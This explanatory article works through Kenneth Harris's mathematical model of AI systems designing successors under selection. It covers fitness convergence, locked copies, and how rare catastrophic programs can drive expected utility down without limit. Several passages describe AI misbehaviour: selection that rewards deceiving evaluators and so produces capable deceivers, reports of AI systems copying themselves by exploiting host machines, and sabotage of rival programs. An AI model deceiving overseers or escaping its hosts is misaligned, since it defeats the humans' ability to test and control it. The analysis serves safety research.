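# Catastrophic outcomes in self-improving selection processes when utility has no lower bound

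## The claim and the ideas behind it

In a self-improving selection process, AI systems design their own successors, and people or automatic tests decide which successors get the computing power to run and to design the next ones. Over many rounds this resembles natural selection, as high-scoring designs multiply and low-scoring ones disappear. The score can climb to the highest level the process can reach, with almost every running system close to that level, while the expected value of the outcome to people falls without limit. The fall comes from a small and shrinking share of systems that do enormous harm.

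The claim comes from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, a paper by Kenneth Harris of University College London's Institute of Neurology, dated 11 April 2026. Harris adapted the mathematics that biologists use for natural selection to programs that write their successors. He proved that under certain assumptions the score converges to its maximum, but warned that catastrophe remains possible even then if the value to humans has no lower bound. He supports the warning with a brief example but no separate theorem, so the conditions under which it comes true still need working out.

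Suppose one system in a million is harmful. If it causes a loss of 1,000 dollars, it lowers the average by 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001 dollars per system, which is negligible. If it causes a loss of one trillion dollars, it lowers the average by 1,000,000 dollars per system, and the average is negative unless each ordinary system does about a million dollars' worth of good.

### The terms

A company might run a thousand AI coding programs. Each week, every program writes a successor, and the company decides how much computing power to give each line of descent. In the model, each of these AI systems is a *program* and each round of design and selection is a *generation*, so this company goes through 52 generations a year.

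*Fitness* is the amount of computing resource that goes to a program's descendants. A program of fitness 2 leaves twice as many running descendants as a program of fitness 1, and a program of fitness 0 leaves none. Harris doesn't specify how people determine fitness. They could base it on performance on computational tasks, or a human judge could assign it after a conversation with the program. *Utility* is the value of a program's operation to humans. A program that repairs a billing system might have a utility of 10,000 dollars, and one that erases a hospital's records might have a utility of minus several million. Selection acts on fitness alone, so utility rises over the generations only to the extent that it correlates with fitness. A program of fitness 0 still runs during its own generation, which may be long enough to do harm.

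A program's *share* is its fraction of the running population. Three faulty programs among the company's thousand have a share of 0.3 percent. In the mathematics a share can be arbitrarily small, but a real population contains a whole number of programs, so a very small share works as the probability that any given program is of that kind. If 30,000 programs are running and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that the population contains a harmful program is about 3 percent.

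The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with one chance in a thousand of paying 500 dollars has an expected value of 50 cents. Harris computes the expected utility of a population in the same way, multiplying the average utility of programs at each fitness level by their share of the population. An expected value can differ from what usually happens. In 97 of 100 populations like the one just described, no harmful program appears, but the other three can still determine whether the expected utility is positive or negative.

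Utility has a *lower bound* if it never falls below some finite value. Someone who buys a share of stock for 100 dollars can lose at most 100 dollars. Someone who sells the same stock short promises to buy it back later at whatever it then costs, and since the price can rise without limit, so can the loss. Each possible loss is finite, but no finite amount is large enough to cover all of them.

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Personal wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, with some people owning a hundred thousand times the average. Adult height is not, and nobody is even twice as tall as the average. Heavy tails matter because they can make the expected loss infinite even when every possible loss is finite. For example, if a loss exceeds *x* dollars with probability 1/*x* for every *x* above 1, losses between 10 and 100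 dollars add about 2.30 dollars to the expected loss. Losses between 100 and 1,000 dollars add the same amount, as does every further tenfold range, so the total grows without limit. Many heavy-tailed losses still have a finite expected value. If the probability is 1/*x*³ instead, the expected loss is 1.50 dollars.

### What convergence leaves open

The fitness of a population converges to the maximum reachable fitness, written *f*\*, if for any margin, however narrow, the share of programs within that margin of *f*\* tends to 100 percent over the generations. For example, if *f*\* is 100 and the margin is 1, then 99 percent of programs might have a fitness above 99 after 50 generations, and 99.9999 percent after 200. The share never has to reach exactly 100 percent, and the remaining programs can have any fitness down to zero.

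Those stragglers hardly move the average fitness, because fitness has a floor at zero and a ceiling at *f*\*. One program in a million at fitness 0 lowers the average by at most 0.0001 when the ceiling is 100. When utility has no floor, knowing that almost all programs are near the maximum fitness limits the number of stragglers but not how much damage the worst of them does.

A short formula shows what decides the matter. Let *s* be the share of harmful programs, *L* the loss that each of them causes, and *G* the utility of each ordinary program. Expected utility is then

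(1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*.

As *s* shrinks to zero, the first part approaches *G*, so the limit of expected utility depends on the product *sL*. Suppose the harmful share in generation *n* is 1/*n*. If utility has a floor, *L* cannot exceed some fixed amount, and the product goes to zero. The product also goes to zero if *L* grows like the square root of *n*, even though utility then has no floor, because the losses grow more slowly than the harmful share shrinks. If *L* equals *n*, the product stays at 1, and expected utility approaches *G* − 1. If *L* equals *n*², the product equals *n*, and expected utility falls without limit even as the share of good programs approaches 100 percent.

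The lack of a lower bound therefore makes the catastrophe possible but is not enough to cause it, because the losses must also grow faster than the share of programs with those losses shrinks. The exception is an infinite loss. Harris uses this case for his illustration, setting utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, so that a program with fitness 0 has a utility of minus infinity. Any positive share of such programs, however small, then makes expected utility minus infinity.

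A small share can also amount to a large number of events. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in a month out of more than a billion. The blocked actions were not necessarily dangerous, and neither their share nor their number shows how much harm the worst of them could have done.

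### Two failures that are easy to confuse

Selection by fitness can also produce a poor typical outcome, a more familiar failure in which the programs with the highest fitness are themselves bad for people. This failure involves no rare event. Harris works out a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. A program with 80 points of capability and 20 of deception then beats one with 90 points of capability and no deception. If the two qualities develop independently, and the assumptions behind convergence hold, selection drives both to their highest reachable values. Almost every running program ends up as a capable deceiver, and expected utility settles at the utility of such a program.

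The claim about utility without a lower bound concerns rare catastrophes, in which the typical program is fine but a vanishingly small minority determines the expected utility. Suppose that in a population of a million programs, 999,999 are worth 10 dollars each and one is worth minus one trillion dollars. A program picked at random is almost certainly a good one, but the expected utility is about −999,990 dollars. If every program were instead worth −5 dollars, the expected utility would be −5 dollars.

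A random sample with no bad outcomes is good evidence about typical programs but very weak evidence about expected utility. If the typical outcome is poor, an inspector who can measure utility will find that on the first draw. But if only one program in a population of a million is catastrophic, an inspector who examines 10,000 still has a 99 percent chance of missing it, and would have to examine 950,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

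A poor typical outcome and a rare catastrophe also call for different remedies. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling the judges, though programs might still find ways to exploit the tests. This addresses the poor typical outcome but does much less about a rare catastrophe, because the programs that cause it may already have a fitness of zero. They leave no descendants, but others like them can appear in the next generation as design errors, and each does its damage in the one generation in which it runs.

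### How far AI systems now build their successors

The process that Harris modelled exists only in part today. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the AI companies, as ETV Bharat notes in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic also rated Claude as "leading" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint explains that "leading" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work that the company measured.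 Anthropic produced these ratings itself by having Claude models grade Claude's work on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its central estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The estimate is fragile, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops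 to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model put themselves at around 12 times their unaided productivity, but that figure deserves the least weight. METR (2026) had already noted in May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

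In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers a process in which AI speeds up many steps while people remain necessary for others, and writes that this "already seems true today". He finds less direct evidence that an AI system could create a significantly more capable successor on its own. Harris assumes in his model that programs do all the designing and that people control only the computing power each program's descendants receive.

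## The selection model and the proof that fitness converges

Harris starts from the fact that natural selection does not always make a population fitter, even in biology. The standard biological model has a finite list of genotypes. Organisms of genotype *n* reproduce at a rate *f*ₙ, their fitness, and mutation gives some of their offspring a different genotype. Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that without mutation, mean fitness rises in every generation by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. Since a variance is never negative, mean fitness never falls. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

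Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean should rise by the variance divided by the mean, which is 1/2. Counting offspring directly gives the same result, since the fitter half leaves three quarters of the offspring and the new mean is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5.

The Price equation covers mutation as well, and it works for any quantity *z* that depends on the genotype:

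change in the mean of *z* = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + Σ *p*ₙ(*z*′ₙ − *z*ₙ).

Here ⟨*f*⟩ is the mean fitness, *p*ₙ is the share of genotype *n* after selection but before mutation, and *z*′ₙ is the average of *z* among the offspring of genotype *n*. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if organisms with a high *z* also tend to be fit. The sum is the effect of mutation. When *z* is fitness, the covariance is Fisher's variance divided by the mean, but the mutation sum can be negative and outweigh this gain. If 40 percent of the offspring of the fitness-3 organisms are born with fitness 1, selection adds 0.5 to the mean and mutation subtracts 0.75 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.6, so mean fitness drops from 2 to 1.9.

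With frequent mutation, the fittest genotype can even lose to a worse one. Harris works this out for a fitness landscape with a single bell-shaped peak in *d* dimensions. If the peak has height *f*ₘₐₓ, and ν is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width, the population's long-run growth factor is

*f*ₘₐₓ × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))] raised to the power *d*/2.

In ten dimensions, a peak of height 100 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of about 0.8 per generation. A peak of height 10 that is ten times as wide gives about 6.1, because most offspring born there stay on the peak, while almost all those born on the narrow one land outside it. Biologists call this advantage of wider peaks "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

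Fisher's theorem is a fair approximation when mutations are rare. An AI system that writes its successor from scratch is far from meeting this condition, because the successor may have little in common with its parent.

### A tree of programs

Harris therefore replaces the list of genotypes with an infinite tree. Its root is the program that people start with. Branches lead from the root to every successor that this program might design, from each successor to every program that it might design, and so on. No program recurs, because even an exact copy that a program makes of itself counts as a new program in the next generation. The set of possible programs is so large that treating it as infinite makes no practical difference. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of them crash or loop endlessly.

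The design probability *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* returns program *n*, given that it returns a successor within its time limit. For each *m*, these probabilities add up to 1. A program *m* that often crashes before designing a successor gets a lower fitness *f*ₘ, and one that can never return a successor has fitness 0. People choose *f* but do not control *Q*, which depends only on the code and the machine that runs it.

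Let *y*(*t*) be the list of quantities of all programs in generation *t*, before any scaling to a fixed total. The next generation is

*y*(*t* + 1) = *QF* *y*(*t*),

where *F* multiplies each program's quantity by its fitness and *Q* then divides the result among its successors. The shares *x*(*t*) are the quantities *y*(*t*) divided by their total.

For example, suppose the root has fitness 2 and designs program A with probability 0.7 and program B with probability 0.3. One unit of the root becomes 1.4 units of A and 0.6 of B, so their shares are 70 and 30 percent. If A has fitness 3 and B has fitness 1, the next generation contains 4.2 units of A's successors and 0.6 of B's, and A's line holds 87.5 percent. The total grew from 2 to 4.8, a factor of 2.4, which is the mean fitness of the 70–30 mixture. In every generation, the total is multiplied by the current mean fitness. Because computing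 power is limited, only the shares describe what is actually running, and doubling every program's fitness would leave them unchanged.

The model as described so far does not guarantee that fitness rises. Consider a tree without branches, in which every program has exactly one possible successor. The first program has fitness 1, the next 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each program makes up the whole population of its generation, so selection has no effect. After 99 rounds of design, every running program has fitness 1/100, and fitness approaches zero as the process continues. People can refuse to run a bad successor, but that does not help if the programs never propose a better one.

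### How lineages grow

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. For example, one program might have fitness 3 and descendants that all have fitness 1, while another has fitness 1 and descendants that all have fitness 2. If each program starts with one unit, the first program's line has 3 units after one generation and stays there. The second program's line has 1, 2 and 4 units after the first three generations, so it is ahead from the third generation on.

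Harris measures this long-run growth with the *lineage exponent*. Let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the total quantity of descendants that one unit of program *n* has after *s* generations. The lineage exponent *g*ₙ is the limit of the *s*-th root of *Z*ₙ(*s*), or the average growth factor per generation. In the example the exponents are 1 and 2. A lineage grows each generation by a factor equal to its arithmetic mean fitness, so the exponent is the geometric mean of these factors over time. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, even though its mean fitness never converges.

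Some lineages have no exponent. For example, fitness might stay at 1 for 4 generations, then at 2 for 16, at 1 for 256, at 2 for 65,536 and so on. Each stretch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the running average keeps swinging between values near 1 and values near 2. For such cases, Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent, which are the limits of the swing.

A program's exponent is in effect the potential of its whole line, so a descendant's exponent can be lower but never higher. Suppose that one unit of program *n* leads, after some generations, to *c* units of program *m*. Then *n*'s line always produces at least *c* times as much as *m*'s line, delayed by those generations. Even a tiny *c* hardly matters over long periods. If *c* is one millionth, its thousandth root is already 0.986, and higher roots are closer still to 1. So *n*'s exponent is at least as large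 as *m*'s.

One of the paper's examples illustrates this thinning-out. Every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the size of the step halves each generation. A root of fitness 1 leads to programs of fitness 1.5 and 0.5, then 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Descendants of the 0.5 program can never exceed 1, and those of the 1.25 program can never exceed 1.5, so both lines dwindle to nothing in relative terms. Only the line that improves at every step keeps the root's exponent of 2.

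Exponents can also determine which of two groups takes over. If we divide all programs into groups S and T and define each group's exponents from its total quantity, the share of S tends to 100 percent whenever the lower exponent of S is greater than the upper exponent of T. To prove this takeover criterion, we choose two numbers *a* < *b* between those two exponents. After some time T amounts to at most *a*ᵗ and S to at least *b*ᵗ, so T's share is at most 1/(1 + (*b*/*a*)ᵗ), which goes to zero. For example, if S grows by 10 percent per generation and T by 5 percent, and S starts at one millionth of T, the two are level after 297 generations, and S has 99 percent about a hundred generations later. When the exponents are equal, the criterion does not determine the outcome. A line whose fitness at time *t* is *t*/(*t* + 1) has the same exponent as a line of constant fitness 1, yet its share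 goes to zero when the two compete, because its quantity shrinks like 1/*t*.

### Preservation and locking

An obvious safeguard against falling fitness is to require that every program have a probability of at least η, a fixed positive number, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris calls this condition *η-preservation*. A program could satisfy it by proposing itself as one of its successors.

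The condition does guarantee a minimum rate of growth. If we start from a program of fitness *f*ₙ and follow only the descendants that are at least as fit as their parents, these make up at least a fraction η of the offspring in each generation. Each has fitness at least *f*ₙ, so the group grows by a factor of at least η*f*ₙ per generation. Some reachable program has fitness arbitrarily close to the maximum *f*\*, and no program's exponent exceeds the root's. The running geometric mean of the whole population's fitness therefore eventually stays above η*f*\* − ε, for any ε > 0.

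The lower bound η*f*\* is low when η is small, and a population can stay at it forever. In the paper's example, the maximum fitness is 1, and every program in a main line has that fitness. A fraction η of each main-line program's offspring are the next program in the line, and the rest are a side program. The side program has fitness 0 if its parent is from an even generation and fitness *b* if its parent is from an odd one. A fraction η of the offspring of each side program with fitness *b* also have fitness *b*, and the rest have fitness 0. When η and *b* are both 0.5, the population's mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625. The product of these means is 0.25, so their geometric mean is 0.5, which equals η*f*\*. Changing *b* changes the two means, but their product is always η².

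The main line never loses fitness here, but half of each program's offspring are failures, and the same is true of its equally fit successor. Passing on fitness is not enough if the successor also inherits the tendency to produce failures.

*η-locking* removes this pattern by requiring every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only be succeeded by another locked copy. A locked line of fitness 97 therefore grows by exactly 97 in every generation, and its exponent equals its fitness. In the model, locking is a property of the programs, since people do not control *Q*. A company could impose something like it by freezing a version of every program it runs and reserving a tenth of that program's allocation for the frozen version. The condition is demanding because the same η has to hold for every program in the tree, however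 advanced.

### Why the fittest locked programs take over

With η-locking and a finite maximum fitness, the mean fitness of the population converges to *f*\* (Theorem 6.6 in the paper). To follow the proof with numbers, we can take *f*\* = 100 and η = 0.1, and choose a threshold *a* between (1 − η)*f*\* = 90 and 100, such as 95. A program is "secured" if it is locked and has a fitness above 95. All other programs, locked or not, make up the remainder.

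The remainder cannot grow by more than a factor of 95 per generation. A program with a fitness of 95 or less adds at most 95 units to it. An unlocked program with a fitness above 95 has a fitness of at most 100, and at least 10 percent of its offspring are locked copies of itself. Those copies count as secured, so the program adds at most 90 units to the remainder. Secured programs add nothing, because they produce only secured programs. After *t* generations, the remainder is therefore no larger than a constant times 95ᵗ.

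The secured programs grow faster. Because 100 is the least upper bound of reachable fitness, the process can reach a program with fitness above 95, say 97, whose locked copies multiply by 97 in each generation. By the takeover criterion, the share of secured programs tends to 100 percent, so the mean fitness is eventually at least 95, or as close to it as one likes. The same argument works for any threshold below 100. Since the mean cannot exceed 100, it converges to 100.

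Theorem 6.7 extends this from the mean to the whole distribution. A program whose fitness is at least ε below the maximum lowers the mean by at least ε times its share of the population, so the share of all such programs is at most (*f*\* − ⟨*f*⟩)/ε. If the maximum is 100 and the mean is 99.9, at most 10 percent of programs can have a fitness of 99 or lower, and at most 0.1 percent can have a fitness of 0. Both bounds go to zero as the mean approaches 100. The theorem holds even if no program attains the maximum. In one of Harris's examples, the best programs have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the population's fitness converges to 1 although no program reaches it.

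The population converges by almost ceasing to innovate. Harris notes as a corollary that the share of locked programs, which design nothing new, tends to 100 percent. His argument also implies how fast the unlocked share shrinks. Unlocked programs come only from unlocked parents, so their total is multiplied by at most (1 − η)*f*\* each generation, while locked lines near the top are multiplied by nearly *f*\*. In the long run, the unlocked share is therefore multiplied by about 1 − η or less each generation. With η at 0.1, a hundred generations reduce it to less than 0.003 percent of its earlier value.

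This matters for rare catastrophes because only an unlocked program can produce a new kind of failure. If the harm comes from new kinds of failure, and each failure does finite damage, the damage per failure has to grow by about 11 percent per generation just to offset their increasing rarity. This calculation doesn't apply to harm from a locked program, whose copies repeat whatever the original did.

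The decline begins only after a program near the maximum has appeared and made locked copies, and the model puts no limit on how long that takes. The decline itself may also be slow. If the locked line of fitness 97 starts at one millionth the size of the remainder, and the remainder grows by the full factor of 95 each generation, the locked line takes 663 generations to reach the same size. At one generation a week, that is almost 13 years.

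### Why fitness needs a ceiling

The proof requires a threshold above (1 − η)*f*\*, which doesn't exist if fitness has no upper bound. The conclusion also fails in Harris's Example 6.11, where a main line of programs has rapidly rising fitness. Each of these programs sends a fraction η of its offspring into a locked line, a small fraction ε to the next program in the main line, and the rest to a successor of fitness 0.

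Let η be 10 percent and ε be 1 percent, and let fitness rise a thousandfold from each main-line program to the next. The newest main-line program is then so fit that its offspring outnumber those of all the older locked lines by about a hundred to one. Of these offspring, 89 percent have fitness 0, so about 88 percent of the whole population are failures. The failures leave no descendants, but the next main-line program is a thousand times fitter again, and its offspring vastly outnumber those of everything that came before, including the locked copies that were supposed to preserve past success. The population is therefore about 88 percent failures in every generation, while its mean fitness grows a thousandfold each time. A smaller ε and a steeper rise in fitness can bring the share of failures as close to 1 − η as one likes.

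The effect depends on each new leader beating the old ones by a wide margin, and on this never ending. The increase need not be as extreme as a thousandfold per generation. With a twentyfold increase and the same η and ε, failures still make up about 55 percent. Harris proves that in the unbounded case mean fitness reaches arbitrarily high values again and again, but he leaves open whether it can also keep dropping back to low ones.

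People can set the ceiling themselves because they choose *f*. A company might decide that no program's descendants will receive more than a hundred times the standard allocation, however well the program performs. Harris tentatively recommends bounded fitness for this reason. However, selection can then no longer distinguish between programs that have reached the cap. These programs may be very different, and the convergence of fitness does not determine which of them ends up running.

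### Whether AI development fits the model

Harris used ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking to help with the proofs and takes full responsibility for them. The steps shown here are elementary enough to check by hand. The assumptions are more open to doubt, starting with the idea that AI systems evolve by natural selection in any useful sense.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave the best-known argument that selection among AI systems will give them the drives of evolved animals, such as self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that this applies biology to AI too simply. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. They compare AI development to domestication, since people who breed AI systems can look ahead and select for docility and obedience.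 Under those conditions, they argue, even a ruthless market would not clearly favour selfish systems. They do accept the danger if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision.

This objection is strong against predicting selfishness from selection alone, but it only slightly weakens Harris's convergence theorem, which holds whatever the fitness function rewards. Harris cites both sides and builds their main point of difference into his model, where programs design their successors deliberately and people decide how much each line may grow. If people reward docility and can measure it, the population converges to the most docile programs the process can reach. If they instead reward something that merely looks like docility, the population converges to that, which is how his model also produces deceptive programs.

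Boudry makes a similar point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He was answering an April 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

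The convergence theorem models selection by a breeder. AI developers now use evolutionary methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts and whole models. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, counts this as domestication too, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small working example. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how its AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants, and keep the successful changes for later generations. In an ecosystem with no breeder, a program's fitness would be the computing power it obtained. The mathematics would still apply to that quantity, but nobody could cap it or insist on locked copies.

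Human control over reproduction may not be enough. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Breeders can only select against faults that show up in testing. This is the argument in the exchange closest to the problem of utility without a lower bound. The reply is a short letter without data, but the earlier example of the inspector who examines 10,000 programs out of a million supports its point about the limits of testing.

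The same researchers doubt that the comparison with domestication is reassuring. Breeders of AI will probably select for cognitive capacity, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and greater capacity may erode their control. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that host them. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Both sides rely on judgement about how near that scenario is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

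Harris calls the model "extremely simplified" and notes, among other omissions, that his programs do not adapt the way they design successors to the state of the population. Lo and Zhao relax this slightly in a different evolutionary model, where each agent generates several variants of itself, keeps the best, and decides how many are worth generating. More variants always speed up adaptation, though the gain levels off on hard problems. If the agent evaluates its variants against the wrong target, generating more only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real outcomes. The tree model lacks this correction because its selection acts on the score that people assign.

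The programs also do not communicate, form coalitions or react to what people do, and people do not react to them. Each program has one fitness value that never changes, and the proof needs this so that a locked line grows by the same factor for ever. Real scores depend on circumstances. A company that replaces its coding tests with harder ones lowers the fitness of a frozen program, and so might a rival program that learns to sabotage it. Communication between agents is already common. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's account of its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the flow of fluids. By that account, roughly 10,000 agents working at once shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. Those agents were searching for a proof, not designing successors, but a company could organise the design of successors in the same way.

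The tree also rules out recombination. Every program has exactly one parent, so two lines can never combine or share code, as software developers often do. If programs had two parents, the next generation would depend on which programs were paired, and the update rule *y*(*t* + 1) = *QF* *y*(*t*) would no longer hold. Harm could also spread more widely if programs shared code, because a faulty component written in one line could end up in hundreds of others and fail in all of them at once, whereas on the tree a program can inherit such a component only from its ancestors.

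## When utility follows fitness and when it does not

Convergence brings almost every running program close to the maximum fitness, but people care about utility. To connect the two, Harris assumes that a population's utility is the sum of its programs' utilities, each weighted by the program's share of the population.

Two programs with the same fitness can have very different utilities, and people may be unable to tell them apart even after reading their source code. The model therefore treats utility as a random quantity whose distribution depends on fitness. Only the average at each fitness level affects the expected utility of the population. This average is the conditional mean utility, μ(*f*). If half of the programs with fitness 80 are worth 30 dollars and the other half lose 10, then μ(80) is 10. The expected utility of generation *t* is

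Ū(*t*) = Σ *x*ₙ(*t*) μ(*f*ₙ).

The same average utility μ can come with very different risks. It is about 10 if all programs are worth 10 dollars, but also if 999,999 programs in a million are worth 11 dollars each and the last one loses a million dollars. μ also doesn't change over time, so programs with fitness 80 have the same average utility in generation 5,000 as in generation 5, even though the later programs may be far more capable and their mistakes more harmful.

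### The theorem and the bound it needs

Theorem 7.1 gives conditions under which utility follows fitness. If η-locking holds, *f*\* is finite and μ is continuous on the interval from 0 to *f*\*, including both endpoints, then Ū(*t*) converges to μ(*f*\*). Continuity means that a small change in fitness produces only a small change in average utility. It also means that μ is bounded on this interval, so μ always lies between −*M* and *M* for some finite number *M*.

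The proof starts with any small tolerance ε. Because μ is continuous at *f*\*, there is a margin δ such that all programs with fitness within δ of *f*\* have a conditional mean utility within ε of μ(*f*\*). These programs together move Ū(*t*) away from μ(*f*\*) by at most ε. For every other program, μ(*f*ₙ) and μ(*f*\*) both lie between −*M* and *M*, so they differ by at most 2*M*. Adding the two groups gives

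|Ū(*t*) − μ(*f*\*)| ≤ ε + 2*M* × (share of programs at least δ below *f*\*).

That share goes to zero because fitness converges, so the last term vanishes however large *M* is. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, Ū(*t*) converges to μ(*f*\*).

Suppose average utility always lies between a loss and a gain of one million dollars, and the margin ε is one dollar. If 1 percent of programs are outside the margin, expected utility could be 20,001 dollars away from its limit. If one program in a million is outside, it is at most 3 dollars away.

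The bound 2*M* is the only part of the proof that limits how bad a program can be. Without it, the last term is a shrinking share multiplied by a difference that can be any size, so the product need not shrink.

The proof requires less than the theorem assumes, since it uses only continuity at *f*\* and boundedness elsewhere. The conclusion would still hold if utility dropped sharply below some passing score because programs that fail the test also tend to delete files. But it could fail if utility jumped at *f*\*. Suppose programs below *f*\* are worth 10 dollars and a program exactly at *f*\* would lose 5 dollars. If the process approaches *f*\* without reaching it, expected utility stays at 10 dollars even though μ(*f*\*) is −5.

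### A floor without a ceiling

In the paper's introduction, Harris states the condition more loosely, saying that utility converges to the value predicted by maximal fitness if it is "bounded below". The theorem itself assumes an upper bound as well as a lower one, because μ is continuous on a closed interval.

If utility has only a lower bound and is continuous at *f*\*, half of the conclusion still holds, because expected utility cannot end up below μ(*f*\*) but can end up above it. When utility never falls below −*B*, programs far from *f*\* lower expected utility by at most *B* times their share, which goes to zero, while programs near *f*\* contribute almost μ(*f*\*). Expected utility can stay above μ(*f*\*) because of programs that do a lot of good but leave no successors. For instance, a program might discover a valuable drug and then fail to design a working successor. If the share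 of such programs halves in every generation while the benefit from each doubles, they always add the same amount to expected utility.

This one-sided result is a case of Fatou's lemma. The looser wording does not weaken the warning about catastrophe, because the lack of an upper bound on utility can only make outcomes better than predicted.

### An infinite loss at zero fitness

In the example where utility equals log *f*, utility has no lower bound. If the maximum fitness *f*\* is 100, a program with that fitness has a utility of about 4.6, and a program with fitness 1 has a utility of 0. Even at a fitness of one trillionth, utility is only about −27.6. If one program in a million has that fitness and the rest have fitness 100, expected utility is about 0.00003 lower than if all had fitness 100. If that one program instead has a fitness of exactly 0, expected utility is minus infinity.

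Expected utility can therefore be minus infinity in every generation, even though the population converges to one in which every program has fitness 100 and utility is 4.6. Theorem 7.1 does not apply because log *f* has no finite value at 0, so no number *M* exists.

The infinite loss persists only if failures never stop entirely. Suppose every unlocked program designs a zero-fitness successor with probability one in a thousand, and a working unlocked successor at least half of the time. The share of unlocked programs shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so every later generation contains some failures. If programs stopped designing failures after generation 500, the last failures would leave no descendants, and the infinite loss would disappear a generation later.

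Taken literally, the example also counts a harmless crash as infinitely bad, because in the model any program that can never return a successor has fitness 0, including one that stops at its first line of code. A more realistic μ(0) would average over many harmless crashes and a few disasters. If one zero-fitness program in a billion does a trillion dollars' worth of damage and the others do none, μ(0) is −1,000 dollars. With μ(0) finite, the theorem's conclusion holds if μ is bounded at the other fitness levels and continuous at *f*\*.

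An infinite loss also makes precautions look worthless. If a developer reduces the share of zero-fitness programs from one in a hundred to one in a trillion, disaster becomes ten billion times rarer, but expected utility is still minus infinity. Logarithmic utility is a valid example of how fitness can converge while expected utility does not, but it is a poor guide to how much rare failures matter in practice.

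### Why an average can miss its limit

The same gap between typical values and averages appears throughout probability theory. A set of university lecture notes, *Uniform Integrability Notes*, illustrates it with a variable *X*ₙ that equals *n* with probability 1/*n* and 0 otherwise. This matches the earlier case where a share 1/*n* of programs each cause a loss of *n*. As *n* increases, the probability that *X*ₙ is not 0 goes to zero, so *X*ₙ converges to 0 *in probability*, the same sense in which the fitness of a program picked at random from the population converges to *f*\*. But the average of *X*ₙ is *n* × 1/*n* = 1 for every *n*, while the average of its limit is 0.

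The missing condition is *uniform integrability*. A sequence is uniformly integrable if there is a single threshold *K* beyond which values add almost nothing to the average absolute value of any term. In symbols, the largest value of E[|*X*ₙ|; |*X*ₙ| > *K*] over all *n* must go to zero as *K* increases, where the expression counts only outcomes beyond *K*. The example does not meet this condition because, for any *K*, every *X*ₙ with *n* above *K* gets its entire average from values beyond *K*. By Vitali's convergence theorem, which the notes also state, if a sequence converges in probability and is uniformly integrable, its averages converge too.

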